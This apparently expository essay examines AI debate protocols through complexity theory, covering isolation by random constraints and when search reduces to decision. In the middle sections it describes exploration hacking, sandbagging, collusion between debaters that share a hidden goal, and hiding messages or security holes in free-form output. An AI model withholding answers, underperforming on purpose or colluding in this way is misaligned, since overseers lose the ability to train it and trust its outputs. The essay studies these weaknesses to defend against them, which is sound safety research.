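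Choosing the first answer among those with the top score would improve the visible quality. Using a coarse score alone, without this tie-break, appears to demand less of the solver. Buhrman and colleagues showed that a helper that finds an assignment with as many zeros as possible can't replace one that finds the first assignment, unless parallel questions to an NP oracle are as powerful as adaptive ones. But several assignments may tie for the most zeros, and the choice among them can again be exploited.

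### Random constraints

One can also add random conditions until only one answer is left, instead of fixing an order. Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, used this idea to show that problems in NP don't become easy when they have at most one solution. Each condition requires a random subset of the answer's bits to contain an even number of 1s, or an odd number, and about half of the remaining solutions meet it.

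The three acceptable research plans are 101010, 101110 and 111011. Suppose the first condition requires an even number of 1s among the second, fourth and fifth bits. This rules out 101010, which has one. If the second condition requires an even number of 1s among the first two bits, it rules out 101110 and leaves only 111011. The debaters had no influence on this result if the conditions came from a public source of randomness after the researcher had settled what counts as acceptable.

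If there are about 2ᵏ solutions, isolating one takes about k conditions. Nobody knows k in advance, so the method picks the number of conditions at random, and its chance of leaving exactly one solution is about 1/n for an answer of n bits. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011), in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, proved that no method can do much better if it chooses its conditions without looking at the problem. If a method that does look had a success rate above 2/3, small circuits could solve every problem in NP, which theorists consider unlikely. Repeating the method about n times gives it a good chance of succeeding at least once.

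When only one solution is left, questions about all its bits can be asked in parallel. In *The Complexity of Generating and Checking Proofs of Membership*, Buhrman and Thierauf called it a main open problem whether parallel questions can find a satisfying assignment without this kind of random help.

Randomness can also produce the even spread that Pfau and Irving want from Alice, without relying on her to randomise. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) describes a 1998 algorithm by Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank that uses an NP oracle to draw solutions with equal probability. A simpler method would suit debate, because the debaters can settle how many acceptable answers begin with each prefix, just as they count primes. Two of the three acceptable plans use published trials and one uses university records, so a public lottery would pick published trials with probability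 2/3. Repeating this for the remaining choices gives each plan a 1/3 chance. For free text, though, giving every answer equal odds would favour ideas that can be worded in more ways.

Pfau and Irving considered random conditions and rejected them for long outputs. In their version, a hash function turns each output into k seemingly random bits, and only outputs whose bits are all 0 qualify. Raising k until the score starts to drop would show how much freedom the system had. With k = 20, the system needs about a million attempts to find a suitable output. But a system could hide security holes across hundreds of lines of code by varying spaces, comments and names, so k might have to be in the thousands, and no efficient algorithm can find an output that meets so many conditions. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026)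 states that modern solvers make random parity conditions practical for logical formulas, but a request for a research plan isn't one. Prefix debates wouldn't avoid this difficulty, because the debaters would still have to know whether a qualifying output exists.

A small k doesn't restrict the important decisions, because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, a system could keep the plan it wants and reword the text until the hash comes out right. The conditions need to apply to those decisions rather than to the wording. This is easy for the research plans, because six bits describe the three decisions. A debater who then writes up the chosen plan can still word it freely, and a 500-word text leaves enough freedom to carry a hidden message. The institute also asks how to set the restrictions if the system deliberately underperforms so that people underestimate the number of good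 answers and restrict the choice too little.

### When a debater withholds its best answer

All these methods depend on the debaters to find good answers, and a debater might choose not to. In exploration hacking, a system avoids certain highly rewarded actions during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses some good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to resist reinforcement learning in this way and found that leading models can reason explicitly about doing so when they know enough about their training.

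A debate is especially vulnerable if both debaters are copies of one model. Suppose Alice knows of an excellent research plan but proposes a mediocre one, and Bob has the same reason to keep quiet about the better plan. The judge can't consider a plan that nobody mentions. In a prefix series, two debaters who withhold every acceptable plan with new data can cause a false "no" and so choose which branch the series follows. Pfau and Irving note that their game has this weakness if Alice and Bob share a hidden goal.

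For this reason, Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. They suggest, for example, training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. They also suggest drawing many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best, which sets a minimum standard that the trained system should be able to reach. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and they call this a major gap in their argument.

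The UK AI Security Institute lists preventing exploration hacking as an open problem and suggests letting debaters propose extensions to solutions that are correct but not maximal. In the advice example, Alice might name four problems with a set of experiments when there are five. Her answer is correct, so Bob has nothing to refute under the usual rules. If he could earn a reward by adding the fifth problem, Alice would lose by leaving it out.

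This would suit answers that can be added to, such as a list of flaws or a survey of the evidence. It would suit a choice between complete alternatives less well, because the better plan doesn't extend the worse one and Bob has to propose a rival. The judge must also be able to tell a real fifth problem from an invented one, or Bob would do just as well by making one up. The reward only helps if Bob wants it more than he wants to keep the fifth problem hidden.

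## Which questions can be answered piece by piece

Every method so far assumes that a series of yes/no questions leads to an answer. For some problems, the obvious yes/no question is easy to settle, but settling it doesn't help find a solution, and complexity theorists have good evidence that asking it about other inputs wouldn't help either. People who run debates can often avoid this problem by asking a different question. For everyday requests, whether a useful question exists depends on how the answer divides into pieces, and sometimes on the order in which the debaters settle those pieces.

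### When existence is easy and finding is hard

A fast test can show that 8,051 has factors other than 1 and itself without revealing them. A more useful question includes a limit: "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and k?" The smallest factor must be at most 89, since 90 × 90 is already more than 8,051. Halving the range from 2 to 89 then takes seven questions:

| Is there a factor between 2 and… | Verdict | The smallest factor is in the range |
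|---|---|---|
| 45? | no | 46–89 |
| 67? | no | 68–89 |
| 78? | no | 79–89 |
| 84? | yes | 79–84 |
| 81? | no | 82–84 |
| 83? | yes | 82–83 |
| 82? | no | 83 |

The answer is 83, and 8,051 = 83 × 97. For a number with n binary digits, the method takes about n/2 questions.

A judge can follow all seven debates. A debater proves a "yes" by naming a factor within the limit, and a "no" by giving the full factorisation, 83 × 97. The judge multiplies the two numbers and uses the fast test to confirm that both are prime, so 8,051 has no factor between 1 and 83. Yes/no problems with short proofs for both answers form the class NP ∩ coNP.

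Many other search problems have a guaranteed solution. In range avoidance, the input is a circuit that turns n bits into n + 1 bits, and the task is to find an output it never produces. The circuit has 2ⁿ inputs and 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible outputs, so at least half of the possible outputs never occur. *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) applies results on range avoidance to constructing several kinds of object that are known to exist but are hard to produce, such as networks in which every large group contains both a pair of acquaintances and a pair of strangers. The answer to "Is there a missing output?" is always yes, so a useful question must be narrower, such as "Is there a missing output that begins with 0?" This question suits a two-move debate in which Alice names such an output and Bob looks for an input that produces it.

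### Theorems about search and decision

A theorem credited to Borodin and Demers (1976) describes the same gap for logical formulas. Hemaspaandra, Rothe and Wechsung, in *Easy Sets and Hard Certificate Schemes*, state it as follows. If P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, there is a set B of formulas such that:

1. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether any given formula is in B.
2. Every formula in B is satisfiable.
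3. No polynomial-time algorithm finds a satisfying assignment for every formula in B.

Most complexity theorists believe the assumption. *The Opacity of Backbones* (2016) points out that if it were false, factoring would be easy and RSA encryption would fail. The questions about factors up to k in the 8,051 example are in NP ∩ coNP, so if every problem in that class had a fast algorithm, a few fast answers would reveal a factor.

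The theorem is compatible with the fact that an oracle for satisfiability can guide the search for a solution. When the prefix algorithm sets x₁ to 0 in a formula from B, the remaining formula may lie outside B. The fast test for B then gives no information about whether the remaining formula is satisfiable, but an oracle for all formulas would still give the right answer. Similarly, a human judge who is good at telling whether a typical request has an answer may be much worse at it when the request comes with a partial answer that nobody would normally write.

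In *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012) used the theorem to construct voting systems, including one in which a fast algorithm can tell whether a single voter could make a given candidate win by voting strategically. Under the same assumption, no fast algorithm can always find the vote that achieves this. They also proved that when the manipulator instead adds or deletes voters or candidates, search reduces to decision in every voting system.

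The question of which voters to delete can be answered one voter at a time. Suppose a candidate can win if the manipulator removes at most five voters. A particular voter can be one of the five exactly when, after that voter is removed, the candidate can win with at most four more removals, which is the original question about a smaller election. A strategic vote, by contrast, is one voter's complete ranking of the candidates, and there is no way to specify half a ranking in the original question and ask about the rest.

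*Efficiently Listing Projected Trees, and Equivalence of Listing and Enumeration* (2026) states this requirement in general terms. The standard reduction needs a splitting algorithm, which divides a problem into two smaller ones by fixing one bit of the answer. If deciding takes time f, splitting takes time s and there are d bits to fix, the search takes time proportional to

(f + s) × d.

This holds only if the smaller problems take no longer to decide and split than the original. In a series of debates, splitting takes little work because it only requires writing down the next question. But the later debates may be harder than the first, depending on the subject.

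The set B is a problem only if the proof of satisfiability must be a satisfying assignment. If any checkable proof would do, the record of the fast test for B would be one. Bellare and Goldwasser (1991, journal version 1994) constructed an NP problem for which search doesn't reduce to decision whatever kind of witness one chooses. They assume that algorithms that may guess a witness can solve more problems in double exponential time than algorithms that can't. In double exponential time, the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is already about four billion for n = 5. The theorem about B is more relevant to requests, because a person who asks for a plan wants the plan and has little use for some other proof that one exists.

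Both theorems are conditional. Proving either failure without assumptions would also prove that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find witnesses directly, and search would reduce to decision for every problem in NP. Recent work has mostly mapped where the reduction holds. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO*, from November 2025, proves that search reduces to decision for a large family of problems in which the input can already contain part of the answer, so an algorithm can add one more piece and ask the same question again. The paper still relies on Bellare and Goldwasser's conditional result to show that the reduction can fail.

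*Ineffectiveness for Search and Undecidability of PCSP Meta-Problems* (2025) studies problems whose inputs are guaranteed to be one of two kinds. For example, a network might be guaranteed either to be colourable with three colours, so that no two linked nodes match, or not to be colourable this way even with five. The decision problem is to tell which kind the network is. The search problem is to colour a network of the first kind using at most five colours. Assuming that some search problems with guaranteed, checkable solutions are hard, the paper shows that not every efficient decision algorithm for problems of this type can be converted into a search algorithm that works on the same inputs. It does not prove that search is harder than decision.

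Prefix questions can fail here because the promise is about the whole network. Once a few nodes are coloured, the promise may no longer guarantee anything about the rest. A judge of research plans could have the same problem if they can tell requests for which an excellent plan exists from requests for which no passable plan exists, but are unreliable on anything in between. An early choice could leave only middling plans, and the judge would then be unreliable on every later question.

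### Asking a different question

These theorems apply to someone who can ask only the original question. People who run debates can ask the prefix questions directly, and these questions are in NP for every problem in NP, as Jenner and Torán point out in *The Complexity of Obtaining Solutions for Problems in NP and NL*. The prefix algorithm therefore works even for the problem that Bellare and Goldwasser constructed. Another option is to ask about weights. *Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace* shows that for any kind of witness, search reduces to asking whether some solution has total weight at most k.

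A better question doesn't make the answer easier to find, though. Suppose both debaters and the judge are polynomial-time algorithms. If a series of debates between them always found satisfying assignments for the formulas in B, then the whole series, debaters included, would be a polynomial-time algorithm for finding those assignments, which the theorem rules out. So for some formulas in B, at least one verdict must be wrong or missing.

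The large number of questions also seems hard to avoid. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar proved that if search reduced to decision for satisfiability in quasi-linear time, which grows only slightly faster than the length of the input, every problem in NP would be solvable in quasi-polynomial time, with a number of steps like n raised to the power log n. Few theorists expect all NP problems to be solvable that quickly. The prefix algorithm takes longer than quasi-linear time because it asks about a formula nearly as long as the original for each of many variables.

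Finally, the judge has to be able to follow the new question. In the factoring debates, the judge only had to multiply and test whether numbers were prime. A claim about all the ways of finishing a plan may not reduce to checks that simple.

### The order of the pieces

A Latin square of order n is an n × n grid filled with n symbols so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. A solved sudoku is an example. Anyone can build one by filling in complete rows from the top without repeating a symbol in any row or column, because Marshall Hall proved in 1945 that rows chosen this way always extend to a full square. If the pieces are rows, the correct verdict on "Can a Latin square begin with these rows?" is therefore yes whenever no symbol repeats in a row or column, which a judge can easily check.

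The textbook chapter *Systems of distinct representatives* gives a short proof. Suppose m of the n rows are full. In the next row, each cell has n − m symbols still available, and each symbol is still available in n − m columns. Any k cells therefore have k(n − m) options between them, counting repeats, and no symbol accounts for more than n − m of these. So the k cells have at least k different symbols to choose from. By a 1935 theorem of Philip Hall, every cell in the row can then be given a different available symbol.

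Halfway through a row, a dead end is possible. One of the chapter's exercises begins like this:

```
1 2 3 4
4 1 2 3
2 4 _ _
```

No symbol repeats in any row or column, but both empty cells in the third row need a 1. Starting that row with 2 and 3 would have worked, because the square could continue with 2 3 4 1 and then 3 4 1 2. Checking that the current row can be finished is enough to avoid such mistakes, since finished rows can always be extended to a full square. Fast matching algorithms can do this check.

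If the cells can be filled in any order, this easy check is no longer enough. Colbourn (1984), in *The complexity of completing partial Latin squares*, proved that deciding whether an arbitrary partly filled square has a completion is NP-complete. The finished square is a short proof of a "yes", but a "no" may have no short proof. The symbols that rule each other out can also be far apart.

Between these extremes are patterns that mathematicians understand well. According to Adams, Bryant and Buchanan (2008), in *Completing partial Latin squares with two filled rows and two filled columns*, Smetaniuk proved in 1981 that a square with fewer than n filled cells always has a completion. With n cells there can be a dead end. For example, if a 4 × 4 square has 1, 2 and 3 at the start of the top row and a 4 further down the last column, nothing fits in the top right corner. Adams and colleagues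 studied squares with two full rows and two full columns, such as this one:

```
1 2 3 4
2 3 _ _
3 4 2 1
4 1 _ _
```

The second row is missing a 1 and a 4, but the last column already has both. Adams and colleagues proved that every square of this type of order six or more can be completed. The full proof is over 100 pages long, while the proof for rows alone takes a paragraph.

Filling a rectangular block in the top left corner is another good order. Ryser proved in 1951 that a block of r rows and s columns extends to a full n × n square exactly when each symbol appears in it at least r + s − n times. For a 3 × 3 block in a 4 × 4 square, a judge would only have to check that every symbol appears at least twice. All these orders lead to the same kind of finished square, so designers of a series of debates should look for an order that lets the judge assess an unfinished answer without considering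 every way to finish it.

### Five tests for informal questions

Nobody appears to have published criteria for deciding which everyday requests suit prefix debates. The formal results suggest five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees in advance on the pieces and the options for each one. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption about debates that divide a claim into subclaims. All parties agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the subclaims, and the rule may reject a division that people would find hard to check.
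2. There is a fact about whether an unfinished answer can still become an acceptable one.
3. Some prefix questions have the correct verdict "no". If every verdict is "yes", the order of the options determines the answer.
4. The judge can see the difference between a piece that leads to an acceptable answer and one that doesn't.
5. Pieces that are far apart have little effect on each other.

The last condition can greatly reduce the number of cases to understand. Suppose a plan has 20 decisions with four options each, and it is acceptable whenever each decision fits the one before. If an unfinished plan has no mismatches so far, its prospects depend only on its latest decision, so there are 20 × 4 = 80 cases. If every decision can interact with every other, there are about 1.5 trillion unfinished and finished plans, and each could have different prospects.

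The table applies the tests to six kinds of answer. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Answer | Agreed pieces? | Can an unfinished answer be right or wrong? | Do questions rule anything out? | Can the judge see the difference? | Are distant pieces independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes: lemmas | Yes | False lemmas; useless ones only if length is limited | Often, if steps are small | Mostly, if lemmas are stated exactly |
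| Program | Yes: design choices and modules | Yes, given a specification | Yes, through limits on time and memory | Often, through tests and arithmetic | Partly: bugs can span modules |
| Diagnosis | Mostly: types of illness, then causes | Yes | Yes | If a test separates the options | Partly: a patient may have two illnesses |
| Actions | Yes: one action at a time | Yes, given a goal | Only with deadlines or irreversible steps | Less well the further off the goal is | Yes, if the current situation records all that matters |
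| Policy | Often disputed | Only relative to stated aims | Yes, through budgets and laws | Often not until it takes effect | Rarely |
| Essay | For the thesis and outline | Only under a clear standard | The thesis does; single words hardly ever | For evidence more than wording | Rarely |

### Proofs, programs and diagnoses

Debating a formal proof line by line can fail to produce a complete proof, even though each line is either valid or not. If a theorem has a proof, it also has one that begins with "1 + 1 = 2", since later lines can ignore that one. Any valid opening can likewise be extended to a full proof, so a series of debates could approve a thousand true but useless lines without a mistake. A limit of 200 lines solves this in principle, because each wasted line leaves less room for the rest. However, the debaters would then have to argue about the length of the shortest proof, which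 is usually much harder to know than whether a line is valid.

Lemmas, the intermediate results of a proof, make better pieces. A false lemma can't be part of a valid proof, and one counterexample is enough to show that a lemma is false. Take the proposed lemma that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. It holds for n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A judge who couldn't have found this counterexample can easily check it. If each lemma includes everything that later steps will use, the debaters can discuss those steps without going back to its proof. A complete proof in a formal language doesn't need a debate, because a computer can check every line.

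Programs have the same weakness when the pieces are lines of code, because almost any harmless first line can begin a correct program. Questions about design choices are more informative. Suppose the task is to find duplicates among a billion customer records within an hour, on a machine that makes a billion comparisons per second. Could an acceptable program compare every pair of records? There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so this would take about 16 years however the programmer writes the rest, and the correct verdict is no. Sorting the records first takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, or 30 seconds, and puts duplicates next to each other.

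Dependencies between modules are harder to control. One function may be safe only if another has already checked the user's input, and a judge who reads each function separately may see no problem in either. A precise description of what each module requires and provides makes such dependencies visible. But debaters can leave something out, so the finished program still needs its own debate or test.

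Diagnosis comes closest of the six to passing all five tests. For a patient with anaemia, the debaters could first settle whether the patient is short of iron, then whether the cause is blood loss, poor absorption or diet, and then the precise source. Each question is about the patient's body and has an answer whether or not anybody completes the diagnosis. Many also have a relevant medical test, such as a measurement of the body's iron stores, which gives the judge evidence besides the debaters' arguments.

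This approach can fail because illnesses can occur together. Heavy periods may fully explain a patient's lack of iron, but the same patient may also have a bleeding tumour in the bowel. If any condition that explains the symptoms is an acceptable diagnosis, the series of debates can miss the tumour even when every verdict is right. The request has to be for a diagnosis that covers every serious cause, which makes the answer a list rather than a single path through the categories.

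### Actions and policies

Actions have a natural order, and the situation after each one often contains everything that matters for the next. In Go, players need to know the current position and a little about earlier ones, but not why anyone made the earlier moves. This makes the fifth test easy to pass, because an early action can affect a later one only through the situation in between.

Reversible actions cause trouble for the third test. Suppose a robot is ten steps from an exit and can always retrace its path. The correct verdict on "Can a successful route begin with a step away from the exit?" is yes, and it is still yes after the robot takes that step. The robot could walk back and forth forever even if every verdict were correct, because without a deadline or budget the questions don't distinguish progress from delay. With a limit of 12 steps, the first step away is still acceptable,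 because it leaves the robot 11 steps from the exit with 11 steps left. A second step away would not be, because the robot would then be 12 steps from the exit with ten left.

A policy recommendation has most of these difficulties. Suppose a city wants less traffic in its centre. One debater lists the options as charging drivers, banning some vehicles or adding buses. Another objects that the real choice is whether to build homes closer to jobs. They disagree about what the pieces are before they have debated any of them. They may also disagree about what counts as acceptable. If the goal is to "improve the city", each judge has to decide by their own values. A goal such as "reduce traffic by a fifth within three years without raising costs for poorer residents" gives them a shared standard for judging a plan.

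Given such a standard, budgets and laws can rule options out. A new underground line won't open in three years. But whether a charge is acceptable may depend on exemptions and on who gets the money, which could be the ninth and tenth decisions on the list. A judge who rules on the charge first must anticipate both. It would be better to treat the charge, the exemptions and the use of the revenue as one piece. Each debate would then have more options, but the judge would no longer have to guess about a much later decision. The judge must still predict how drivers will react, and the evidence from other cities may not apply.

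### "Is there a good essay that begins with 'The'?"

For almost any topic, the correct verdict on whether a good essay can begin with "The" is yes, and the same is true of "A", "In" or "Seven". A skilled writer can build a good essay on nearly any opening. Even a false first sentence can work if the writer then calls it a common mistake. The verdict therefore gives no reason to choose "The" over another word.

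If the correct verdict is yes 99.9% of the time, learning it provides about 0.011 bits of information on average by Shannon's measure, so a hundred such debates provide about one bit. A judge who always said yes without reading the debates would be right 99.9% of the time, so high accuracy on these questions would be no evidence that debate was helping.

Settling the thesis first works better. For example, an essay on how much the printing press contributed to the Reformation could have one of three theses: the press was the sole cause, it sped up a movement that had other causes, or it made no difference. A good essay here is one that makes true claims and deals with the strongest evidence against them. A debater can challenge the "sole cause" thesis by pointing to Jan Hus, who led a movement for church reform in Bohemia decades before Gutenberg's press. The huge number of printed pamphlets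 that spread Luther's ideas is evidence against the "no difference" thesis. When asked whether a good essay could defend either of these theses, a judge can answer "no" both times and check the reasons in a history book.

The outline comes next. An outline that leaves out Hus fails the standard if Hus is among the strongest evidence against the essay's thesis. Choosing among three theses takes at most two debates, and choosing four main points, each from eight candidates, takes 12. Spelling out 500 words would take about 3,000. A debater then writes the text, and a whole-answer debate tests it.

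This works only if the standard concerns truth and evidence. If "good" means only well written, all three theses can lead to a good essay, and the question about the thesis is as uninformative as the question about "The". An essay with a sound outline can also be dull or confusing. Style depends on connections across the whole essay that no list of main points captures, such as an ending that returns to an image from the opening.

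### Can thresholds handle quality?

One possible fix is to ask about the highest-scoring essays instead of merely good ones. Suppose every essay has a score from 0 to 100. The debaters could first find the highest possible score, as with the cheapest tour, and then settle prefix questions about essays with that score. If the maximum is 93 and very few essays achieve it, most first words lead to no such essay, so "Is there an essay scoring 93 that begins with 'The'?" becomes an informative question. This solves the problem if the scores are exact and the verdicts are correct.

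When the judge is human, imprecise scores make it hard to rank essays of similar quality. Suppose the judge's ratings of an essay are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points, and two essays differ in true quality by one point. A judge who rates each essay once will put them in the right order about 56% of the time. To get the order right 99% of the time, the judge would need about 270 independent ratings of each. Nobody can list all the essays that might score 94 either, so in practice the "highest score" is the highest one that the debaters know how to reach and can persuade the judge to award.

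The judge could avoid scores and simply compare the two alternatives at each step. Let V(z) be the highest score of any essay that begins with the pieces z. With perfect comparisons, the series always keeps an alternative with the same V. Now suppose the judge can't tell two alternatives apart when their best essays differ by δ points or less. Each choice can then lower V by up to δ, and no later choice can raise it again, so after m choices the essay may be as much as

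m × δ

points below the best one. With δ = 2, the 14 debates about the thesis and outline could cost 28 points in the worst case. To keep the loss below five points, the judge would have to notice differences of about a third of a point. For 3,000 debates about wording, the limit would be less than 0.002 points.

Thresholds therefore help when the choice of a piece makes a large difference to quality. If the best essay for one thesis would score 85 and the best for another would score 55, a threshold of 70 separates them even if the judge is fairly imprecise. But the best essay that begins with "The" and the best that begins with "In" might differ by a tenth of a point. Both words get a "yes" at a threshold of 70, and the judge would be guessing at any threshold between their scores.
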